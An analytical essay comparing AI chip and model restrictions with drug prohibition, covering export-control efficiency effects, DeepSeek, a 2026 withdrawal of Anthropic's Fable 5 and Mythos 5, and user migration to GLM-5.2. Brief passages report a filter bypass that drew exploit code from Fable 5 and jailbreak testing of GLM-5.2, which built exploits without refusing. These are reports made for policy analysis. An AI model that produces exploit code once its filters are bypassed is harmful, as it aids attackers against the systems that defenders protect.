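| Chip or server | About $286,000 a server in the Taiwan case, probably not the same for every model | Smugglers favour the most powerful chips more than legal buyers do | Most known cases involve top models, but legal buyers wanted the same ones, and smugglers also sold A100s and gaming cards |
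| Account | Lost fees and the cost of opening a replacement | Heavier use and dearer plans if bans ignore usage; many lightly used accounts if heavy use triggers bans | Distillation through many accounts fits the prediction for bans on heavy use; no before-and-after comparison |

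## Whether restrictions make AI models more efficient

A developer who cannot get more chips can still try to get more work out of each one. If chip limits push developers to do that, the limits raise efficiency, which is the closest thing in AI to a drug's effect per gram.

In the month that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Brookings (2025) suggested that American export controls may be speeding up the progress they were meant to slow, because Chinese engineers are finding ways to use limited computing power more efficiently. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the stronger claim that hardware constraints "forced" Chinese developers to pioneer efficient methods.

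A commenter on an online forum about AI risk compares limits on computing power with drug prohibition. The commenter cites Michael Pollan's book *The Botany of Desire* for the claim that prohibition sped up the breeding of strong cannabis, because growers needed more potency per unit of weight and volume. The commenter thinks software progress is slower than it could be because the leading companies rely on huge numbers of chips, and that a cap on computing power would speed it up. A cap might also shift progress to small groups around the world that regulators would struggle to identify.

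### Whether scarcity gives developers a reason to economise

Software that does the same work with fewer chips saves more money per chip when chips are expensive. But a company pays for the research once and can use the improvement on every chip it owns, so companies with more chips gain more from it. In an invented example, an American company has a million chips that cost $30,000 each, and a Chinese company has 50,000 that cost $60,000 each. Software that does the same work with 10 percent fewer chips saves the American company $3 billion and the Chinese one $300 million. The Chinese company has the stronger incentive only if an extra chip is worth more than $600,000 to it, which could happen if it can't buy more chips at any normal price.

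Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that developers with few chips may also innovate more because they may take bigger risks. A company that tries an untested method on an enormous training run loses a lot if it fails, so the richest developers may prefer proven methods. But finding better methods also takes computing power. According to Epoch AI, most of what AI companies spend on computing goes to experiments, and many of the most important methods came from OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of chips.

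*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations and estimates what share of them developers could still have found under various caps on computing power. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, and that rival states probably already have enough hardware for current kinds of innovation. If so, restricted developers can keep innovating, but that doesn't mean they will innovate more than they would have with plenty of chips.

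### How fast costs fall anyway

Even without enforcement, developers also have a reason to cut costs, because cheap models sell. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks. Chip limits therefore make models more efficient only if they produce gains beyond those that price competition would produce anyway.

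In data up to early 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on a test fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write). Epoch AI's price table lists the $0.07 model as Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, from Google, which faces no chip limits.

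More recent estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of running a whole test instead of the price per token, because newer models often write far more tokens before they answer. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives very roughly the same range. It also warns that the earlier figures are not ideal evidence, partly because developers may tune models to do well on particular tests.

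Prices were still falling quickly in the middle of 2026. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July at $1 per million input tokens, with the company's flagship, released eleven weeks earlier at $5. Luna scored higher on 9 of 23 tests, including most of the tests of professional work, but did much worse at recalling details from long documents. So a company that faced no restrictions was selling a model close to its recent best for a fifth of the price.

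Prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper or sellers accept smaller profits, and neither makes a model more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both influences. They looked only at open-weight models, which any company can offer, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left an improvement of about 3-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their more exact figure of 3.22-fold for a test of graduate-level science, with a 90 percent range of 1.54 to 6.75.

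The 3.22 figure is close to the older trend. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months over 12 years, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. Most of those years came before the first chip controls in October 2022. Comparing the two figures gives no evidence that progress sped up after the controls, but they measure different things, and the range around 3.22 is wide enough to hide a large change.

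Research on capability per parameter, or weight, shows a steeper trend. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) calls this measure "capability density". A model with 10 billion weights that performs as well as a reference model with 30 billion has a density of 3. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports that density doubled about every 3.3 months across the 29 open models that the Tsinghua University group studied, which would be a 12-fold increase a year.

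This rate does not apply to everything a model can do. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) accepts a similar rate for reasoning tests. But across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, it found almost no improvement in how many facts a model of a given size can recall. Small models have become much better at reasoning, but they still recall fewer facts than large ones. A single trend across all developers also can't show whether scarcity caused the improvement.

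Some ways to make a model cheap to run are harder for a developer who is short of chips, such as training a small model for much longer than usual. *Efficiency vs Capability* cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more computing power in training can cut the computing power needed to run the model by about a factor of 10. A company with many customers may find this worthwhile, but it needs the chips up front.

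### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek is the main example in the argument that scarcity drives efficiency. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on Nvidia H800s, which have slower links between chips and were legal to sell to China until October 2023. Its R1 model, which works through problems at length before answering, came out a month later.

DeepSeek's engineers attribute some of V3's design to the chip limits. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) notes that Nvidia had slowed the links between H800 chips "for regulatory compliance" and describes DeepSeek's workarounds. The company added eight network cards to each server to make up some of the lost speed. During training, it avoided splitting individual calculations across several chips because that requires constant communication. It also reduced waiting by having chips exchange one set of results while computing the next.

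These changes helped DeepSeek work around a weakness that other developers' chips did not have. They are good evidence that the limits changed its engineering, but weaker evidence that the limits made its models more efficient than they would have been on H100s, since faster links would have made some of the work unnecessary.

DeepSeek's largest saving came from a method that is useful on any chip. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case 37 billion of 671 billion. This cuts the computing per token about 18-fold. Google researchers had published a version of this method for language models in 2017, long before the controls.

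In a 2024 interview translated by MR Online, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had to explore new model structures to get better results from limited resources. But Liang also estimated that China's best models needed about twice as much computing power as the world's best to reach the same performance. By that estimate, nearly two years of controls had not yet put Chinese developers ahead on efficiency.

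DeepSeek's skill may also come from its owner, the trading firm High-Flyer. Allen told the House science committee that trading firms often run their own data centres and look for unusual ways to make them faster, and that DeepSeek's methods show this influence. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts a Financial Times report that High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, before the controls. Only four other Chinese companies had that many.

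V3 also departed less from the trend than its reputation suggests. Allen pointed out that the widely quoted training cost of $5.576 million covers only the final training run. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that even this figure was no surprise. DatacenterDynamics quotes his reasoning that costs fall about 4-fold a year and that V3 was about a factor of 2 behind the best American models of the year before, so a cost 8 times lower would be "totally normal". His argument calls for caution because he competes with DeepSeek and wants tighter chip controls, but the rate he assumes is not far from the independent estimates.

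American developers soon matched V3 on price. In Epoch AI's table, V3 cut the lowest price for a score as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on graduate-level science questions from $2.19 to $0.48 per million tokens. Six weeks later Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher for $0.18. The table follows 21 combinations of test and score, and in all of them the cheapest model at the end came from Google, Microsoft or Meta. (A low price can also mean a thin profit, and DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer among the record holders, so the table may leave out other cheap Chinese models.)

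It is harder to know whether American companies copied DeepSeek's methods, because most do not publish how their best models work. *Dario Amodei — On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a reader's notes on an essay by Amodei, quotes his prediction that others would soon apply any of DeepSeek's innovations that American companies had not already discovered.

DeepSeek has since kept reducing the computing and memory its models need. Its V4 models, released in April 2026, mainly save on long documents. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for everything so far, which takes a lot of memory. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes compressing these results and storing them less precisely, which reduces them to about 2 percent of their size in a common older design when the text is a million tokens long. At that length, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the computing per token and 10 percent of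 the memory that the company's previous model needed, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes from the technical report.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a model that goes further. Its main part has 552 billion weights, but it uses only 8 billion per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing. The paper attributes the new design to the cost of handling long texts, which every developer faces.

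### Comparing restricted and unrestricted developers

A fair test would measure how quickly efficiency improved each year, among developers under chip limits and developers without them, before and after October 2022. The effect of the limits would be

(restricted after / restricted before) ÷ (unrestricted after / unrestricted before)

Suppose yearly gains rose from 3-fold to 6-fold in China and from 3-fold to 4-fold in the United States. Chinese gains would have doubled, while American gains would have risen by a third. The limits would therefore explain only a 1.5-fold increase in Chinese gains, and only if nothing else had changed differently in the two countries.

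Nobody seems to have published this comparison, and it would be difficult to make. There were few language models before October 2022, and DeepSeek did not exist until 2023. Chinese companies could also buy H800s legally for another year. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) presents the Chinese company Tencent as an example of good software making up for weak chips, but also reports that major Chinese AI companies were still obtaining restricted ones. A model trained partly on H100s is weak evidence of the effect of not having any.

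Developers also copy each other. If scarcity led DeepSeek to a better method and American companies then adopted it, efficiency would rise equally in both countries, and the test would miss a real effect. Copying in the other direction could make the test show an effect that doesn't exist. Epoch AI thinks that distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one, may let developers use several times less computing power, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. A distilled model looks efficient because nobody counts the computing power used to train the original.

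Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) came closest to a fair test in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimated how efficiently each developer turned the computing power used for training into scores on a broad knowledge test, after adjusting for release date. The table converts their estimates into multiples of small developers' efficiency, so a developer with a figure of 5 needed a fifth as much computing power as small developers for the same score.

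| Developer | Country | Efficiency compared with small developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | 61 |
| Microsoft | United States | 60 |
| 01.AI | China | 23 |
| xAI | United States | 13* |
| OpenAI | United States | 10* |
| Anthropic | United States | 8.7* |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 7.0 |
| Google | United States | 6.2 |
| Meta | United States | 4.8* |
| DeepSeek | China | 2.3* |

*Not significantly different from small developers at the 5 percent level.

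Chinese developers show no common advantage, and DeepSeek ranks last. But the ranking is rough. Microsoft and Nvidia released small models that had learned from larger ones, which made them look more efficient than they were. The figures for most closed models rely on outside guesses about their size. The study also leaves out reasoning models such as R1. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger half of the major developers' models, DeepSeek was about level with Google and well ahead of Meta, but still behind OpenAI.

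Even a reliable ranking would not show how the controls affected efficiency, because it has no figures from before them. DeepSeek might have been just as efficient with all the chips it wanted. But the developers with the fewest chips do not tend to rank near the top, as they should if scarcity were a powerful cause of efficiency.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, instead compares how fast prices fell, and finds no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. This is weak evidence that the rates were the same, because only 9 of the 62 price records come from Chinese companies. Du also finds that prices began to fall faster in May 2024, when DeepSeek launched its V2 model at $0.14 per million tokens and OpenAI launched GPT-4o at a sixth of GPT-4's original price. The controls could still have had an indirect effect if they made DeepSeek efficient and DeepSeek then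 started a price war. But OpenAI's cut came in the same month, too soon to be a response to V2.

Studies of export controls in other industries don't settle the question either, because they don't show how much computing power an AI model needs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by controls spent more on research and filed more patents. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares restricted companies with similar unrestricted ones, which is the right kind of design, but it measures financial performance.

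Better evidence could come from restrictions with a clear date, such as the few months in 2025 when the United States blocked H20 sales to China. Researchers could check whether the next models from Chinese companies that depended on H20s improved faster than those from Chinese companies that had other chips. They would need to know which chips each company used, but few companies disclose this.

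For the most capable models, a shortage of chips looks much more like a handicap. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to computing power. According to minutes of an investor meeting seen by the Chinese news service Yicai, Liang said in July 2026 that all the differences between China and the United States in talent, model capabilities and applications come down to computing power. Yicai's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* notes that neither Liang nor the company has confirmed the minutes.

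### Why prices fall under restrictions

Enforcement normally makes a drug more expensive than it would be if legal, but models from restricted developers are often cheaper than rivals' models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In* gives V4-Pro's price as about $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with roughly $25 to $30 from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

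One reason is that the controls apply to chips and not to what the chips produce. Heroin dealers risk arrest with every sale and charge customers more because of it. DeepSeek can sell answers openly, advertise its prices and let other companies run its models, so competition pushes the price down towards the cost of computing.

Efficiency also improves fast enough to hide the added cost of chips. Suppose smuggling doubles the price of a server, and servers are the only cost of running a model. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the cost of a given task returns to its original level in under eight months. Customers would see prices fall almost every year, even though each task cost twice as much as it would have without the controls. Falling prices are therefore not evidence that the controls have failed to raise costs.

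Prohibition made alcohol more expensive, so some people drank less, which offset part of the harm from stronger drink. With AI, a restriction on chips may delay when a particular capability becomes affordable, but the price of that capability keeps falling for everyone, including people who want to misuse it.

Scarcity can still keep a price up for a while. Longport's *DeepSeek V4 Shockwave* reports that V4-Pro was much more expensive than the smaller V4-Flash because DeepSeek had too few chips to serve it widely, and that the company expected to cut the price later. Export controls may be partly responsible, but TechRepublic reports that DeepSeek's competitors were also raising prices and limiting use to manage demand.

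## What users turned to when a model was withdrawn

Chip limits act on developers over months or years, so their effects are easy to confuse with ordinary progress. A more direct test of the iron law came in June 2026, when US government action took two leading models offline in one evening and their users had to find alternatives.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

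At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told customers that evening. The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that remote use of software had not counted as an export under the department's published opinions, and that a customer with employees in Canada soon sued.

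The government was concerned about safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its filters, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, attackers who lost access to Fable 5 under the order could still use other models to do what the reported technique allowed.

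The department loosened the order on 26 June, when a second letter allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) put their number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, so people looking for a new American replacement for Fable 5 could not get it either. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back the next day with an extra filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also stops more harmless coding requests than before and passes them to Opus 4.8.

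### The arrival of GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, got the most attention of any replacement. Z.ai offered it to subscribers of its coding plan on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June, according to Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026).

Z.ai must have finished GLM-5.2, or nearly finished it, before the order, even though those dates make the release look like a response. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 am on 13 June, Beijing time, and nobody trains a model with about 744 billion weights in a day. It is less clear whether Z.ai had always planned to launch that weekend or brought the date forward by a few days.

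The order may still have helped Z.ai by drawing attention and money to it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that its shares rose as much as 42 percent on 22 June, taking its market value past $128 billion. By 17 July, less than a month later, that value had fallen by about half, to $65 billion. Z.ai also had a good new model, which could have excited investors whatever happened to Anthropic.

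### Whether the replacement was stronger

GLM-5.2 matched or beat Fable 5 on some tests. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 finished about 10 points ahead on Design Arena, where people vote on how a model's coded designs look. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 34.3 percent and Fable 5 scored 30.7 percent on PostTrainBench, which measures how well a model can improve other models by training them further. In a similar vote on web development, Fable 5 led by 1,654 points to 1,593, which on the usual scale for such ratings means winning about 59 percent of direct comparisons.

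The difference was much larger on long tasks. AA-Briefcase tests models on office work that would take a person weeks and involves thousands of scattered documents. Fable 5 scored 1,587, Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266. At those scores, Fable 5 would beat GLM-5.2 about 86 percent of the time. Fable 5 cost an average of $31 a task, compared with $2.40 for GLM-5.2.

The government was concerned about hacking, so cybersecurity tests matter most here. The most quoted comparison came from Semgrep, which sells tools for finding security flaws. It tested whether models could spot a common flaw in web applications that lets users see someone else's data by changing an ID number in a request. Semgrep scored the models by F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 percent and is high only if a model finds most of the real flaws and raises few false alarms.

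GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 37 percent with Opus 4.6 and 28 percent in a row that Semgrep labels "Opus 4.8/4.7". Despite the title, Semgrep tested neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5. It also warned that the results came from one task, one dataset and one run. The software around the model made far more difference than the choice of model. GPT-5.5 scored 20 percent with a plain prompt and 61 percent inside Semgrep's own product, which first listed the places worth checking. The result shows that a free model could compete with Opus 4.8 at one kind of bug-hunting, but it is not direct evidence about the models the government had restricted.

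The US government's tests are more informative. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model with several American ones, including Mythos Preview, which came before Mythos 5. The scores are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
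| Building working exploits for a browser component (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hard hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing reported bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

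GLM-5.2 matched the others on science questions, but Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high at building exploits. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at this than any other model, so the gap between GLM-5.2 and the withdrawn models was probably at least as wide. Anyone who switched from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 got a less capable model for most difficult work, which is the opposite of what the iron law predicts if potency means capability.

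### Whether it was less supervised

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 openly malicious requests, and the model refused most of them, even when testers added a public jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past refusals). But on ten tasks that asked it to build exploits step by step without stating any bad intention, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, although less often than other Chinese ones.

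These results are for GLM-5.2 with its refusals still in place, and nobody monitors people who run the weights themselves. At the other extreme, Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse and set the model's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless.

GLM-5.2 was less capable than Fable 5, but it may have been more useful to somebody who wanted to attack a bank, because it would attempt the work. CAISI tested the American models with their outer filters switched off, so the scores in the table overstate what an ordinary customer could have got from Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers were worried that GLM-5.2 made hacking ability much cheaper and easier to get.

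The order probably did not cause that. The attacker could have downloaded GLM-5.2 on 16 June whether or not Fable 5 was online, and already had a reason to prefer it, since Fable 5's filters were meant to block attackers. Most of the users whom the order did push towards GLM-5.2 had ordinary programming to do and no particular use for a model that refuses less.

### Who switched

The best usage figures come from gateways, which let software developers use many companies' models through one account. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) collected daily traffic data from one gateway, OpenRouter, and concluded that GLM had taken market share from Anthropic. Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6 percent at the end of June, while GLM's rose from zero to 6.7 percent.

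The GLM figures seem to count only the new version. The article's daily data show that the previous version, GLM-5.1, was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. The table combines the versions and converts the shares into approximate amounts.

| Week | All models (trillion tokens) | Anthropic | GLM, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June (before Fable 5) | 24 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
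| 9–15 June (Fable 5 online for four days) | 29 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| 16–22 June | 32 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 23–29 June | 32 | 5.6 | 2.3 |

Anthropic's traffic fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens a week after the shutdown, and GLM's rose by about 1.9 trillion. Even if all of that lost traffic went to GLM, it would account for only a sixth of GLM's growth. On the more generous assumption that Anthropic would otherwise have kept its 20.7 percent of a growing market, it would have had another 1.0 trillion tokens a week, about half of GLM's gain. The rest must have come from other companies' customers or from new work.

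The daily figures also suggest that the launch of the new GLM version affected GLM's traffic more than the order did. On the three days after Fable 5 went offline, two of which fell on a weekend, GLM-5.1 handled 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, less than usual. GLM's traffic on OpenRouter jumped only on 16 June, when the new version came out there. Users who urgently needed a replacement would not have waited for it, though they may not have seen GLM-5.1 as a replacement because it was a much weaker model.

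Most people probably used a different Claude model. At the end of June, with Fable 5 still switched off, Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter was more than a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 launched. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, told companies that Opus 4.8 was still available but warned them to check their own rules before rerouting work to another model. These users moved to a weaker model from the same company, which could still watch for misuse.

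Figures from Vercel, another gateway, with more business customers, show a similar pattern. Within four days of its release, Fable 5 was getting 22 requests for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). GLM-5.2's daily traffic then grew about 50-fold in the second half of June, from a very small base. Anthropic still took 61 percent of all spending in June, down from 65 percent in May and about the same as in April.

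Open-weight models had 29 percent of Vercel's traffic in June, up from 11 percent in April, but most of the increase came from DeepSeek's models, and it began before anyone restricted Fable 5. Open-weight models accounted for less than 4 percent of spending. Developers were already sending bulk work to cheap models and keeping expensive ones for work where mistakes do more harm. GLM-5.2's listed price was $1.40 per million input tokens, against $10 for Fable 5, so it would have attracted some of the bulk work even without the restriction.

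### Whether they came back

Customers returned to Anthropic more readily than to Fable 5. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses spending data from a business payment card issuer, found that 43.5 percent of American businesses paid Anthropic in July, 1.1 percentage points more than in June. The August Financial Times article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* says Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered.

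Fable 5 accounted for only 8.0 percent of spending on Anthropic's models in July, according to Ramp figures quoted by Willison, while Opus 4.8, at half the price, accounted for 28.0 percent. The order may have kept users from getting into the habit of using Fable 5. But the model also returned with stricter filters, and after the first week subscribers had to pay for it separately. Later in July Anthropic released the cheaper Opus 5, which soon overtook Fable 5.

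The move towards cheap models continued after the order ended. DeepSeek became the second-largest provider on Vercel in July, and the average price customers paid per token fell 13.6 percent, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). If the order had been the main cause, the move should have slowed once Fable 5 was back, unless people who had switched in June didn't switch back. Monthly totals can't rule that out because they don't track individual customers. Gateway users can change models by editing a line of code, so they probably switch more than people who subscribe to a single chatbot.

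### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

The June order has no control group, since Anthropic shut the models down everywhere at once, but an earlier restriction in Italy does. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns, while it remained available in the rest of the European Union. The case is dated by AI standards, because the ChatGPT of that time often produced faulty code, but it is one of the few restrictions whose effects researchers have been able to measure against unaffected countries.

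Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in the Italians' activity with the change in the others', from the four working days before the block to the four after it. About 23 percent of the programmers produced something on a typical day. They estimated that the block raised this share by 0.6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

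Less experienced programmers became about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think these programmers had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, but they acknowledge that ChatGPT may only have been a distraction. Italians also closed fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks), which suggests ChatGPT did help with routine work.

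People more often quote a different result, that the block halved Italian programmers' output. It comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which the 2024 paper replaced. The figure covers only the publishing of finished versions of programs. On a given day 2.4 percent of users published one, and the likelihood fell by 1.2 percentage points for two working days. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their work showed no significant change.

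The same research compared Italy with a weighted combination of other EU countries that had followed a similar path until the block, to measure attempts to get round it. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be somewhere else, were 52 points higher than expected on the first Monday, on a normalised scale of 0 to 100, and averaged about 21 points higher over the week. Searches don't show that people used VPNs, but the number of Italians connecting to Tor, a network that disguises where users are, through hidden entry points also rose by about 9 percent. Use of Tor's ordinary entry points, which are easier to block, hardly changed.

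Italians who used a VPN to appear to be in another country got the same ChatGPT as before, with the same abilities and refusals. This worked because OpenAI was still serving users outside Italy. In June 2026, a VPN could not give anyone access to Fable 5, so people who wanted it had to use another model or wait.

### How far open-weight models trail

How good that other model can be depends on how far the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. In July, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, probably the strongest open-weight model at its release, and found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. In cybersecurity, it matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. That four-month gap is smaller than the 6 to 12 months given in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

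By August the gap looked smaller still. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 60 on a widely used index that combines nine tests, while the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.3 had gained 7 points on GLM-5.2 in two months, and at that pace another 3 points would take less than a month. In Z.ai's own tests, it beat Mythos 5 at finding known vulnerabilities in source code, by 84.5 percent to 83.8. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) gave a more modest assessment, placing it level with Opus 4.8.

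Public tests probably understate the gap, because developers can tune their models to do well on them. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. But on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and never published, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. It trailed Mythos Preview by 38 points on PortBench but by only 14 on the public bug-fixing test. Four to six months is therefore a better estimate of the gap in the summer of 2026 than one month, and the gap may have been longer for the hardest tasks.

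If the order had pushed users and money to open-weight developers, the gap should have started closing faster after June. GLM-5.3's quick progress fits that, but two months is a short time to train a much better model, and Z.ai had presumably started work on it earlier. Withdrawing a model may also slow developers who are trying to catch up, since they can't distil a model that is offline.

### What a delay is worth

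One reading is that withdrawing a model achieves nothing lasting. Within months, anyone can download a model as good as the one the government blocked, with no company behind it for the government to summon. More than 100 technology and security executives asked the Commerce Department to lift the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it.

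The case for delay starts from the same facts. If an open-weight model with the same hacking ability is four months away, defenders have four months to find and repair the flaws it would exploit. Defenders had already used such a head start that spring. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found between April and late May, when only selected organisations could use it. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

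Suppose, in an invented example, that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, that defenders who have it repair 50 a week, and that attackers get an equally good open-weight model after 16 weeks. By then defenders have repaired 800, and the attackers find 200. If a government withdraws the model from defenders as well, nobody repairs anything and the attackers find all 1,000, only 16 weeks later than they might have. The delay is the same in both cases, and most of its value comes from what defenders do with it. (Real repairs help only people who install them, so even 800 would not make everyone safe.)

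For its first two weeks, the June order was closer to the bad case. Partners who were using Mythos 5 for defence lost access to it, although about 200 organisations kept the older Mythos Preview. At 50 repairs a week, losing two weeks would leave 100 flaws open. The letter of 26 June moved towards the good case by restoring defenders' access to Mythos 5 while Fable 5 remained unavailable.

Some harms cannot be guarded against in advance. A delay then prevents only the harm that would have happened while it lasted, though it may still be worthwhile if that harm is serious. Whether or not the harm can be guarded against, the delay cannot last much longer than open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. It has no benefit when open-weight models can already do what worried the government, as Anthropic found with the exploit in Amazon's report.

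Z.ai also seems to think a delay is useful. When it launched GLM-5.3 in August, it withheld the weights because of the model's hacking ability, so for a time people could use it only through servers that somebody controlled.

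## Products altered by their makers to prevent misuse

Keeping the weights private, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, limits who can run a model. A developer can also change the model to make it less useful for doing harm. Drug traffickers have no reason to alter their products this way, but legal manufacturers of alcohol and painkillers have done so. The results depended on how easily people could undo the change and what substitutes they could get.

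### Industrial alcohol under Prohibition

During Prohibition, factories could still use alcohol to make products such as varnish, but the law required manufacturers to denature it by mixing in substances that made it unfit to drink. According to *Enforcement*, anyone could buy completely denatured alcohol without a permit, because the government regarded it as undrinkable. Some industries could not work with those additives and needed a permit to buy specially denatured alcohol, whose additives were easier to remove. Most of the industrial alcohol that reached bootleggers was of this second kind.

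The Wickersham Commission accepted that a skilled chemist with the right equipment could recover drinkable alcohol from almost any mixture. Officials had stopped using deadly additives for about two years, but Time reported, in an article with seizure figures for 1929, that officials were bringing them back because bootleggers had learned to remove the milder ones. In one formula for varnish makers, four gallons of wood alcohol, which can blind or kill, replaced two gallons of gasoline for every 100 gallons of alcohol.

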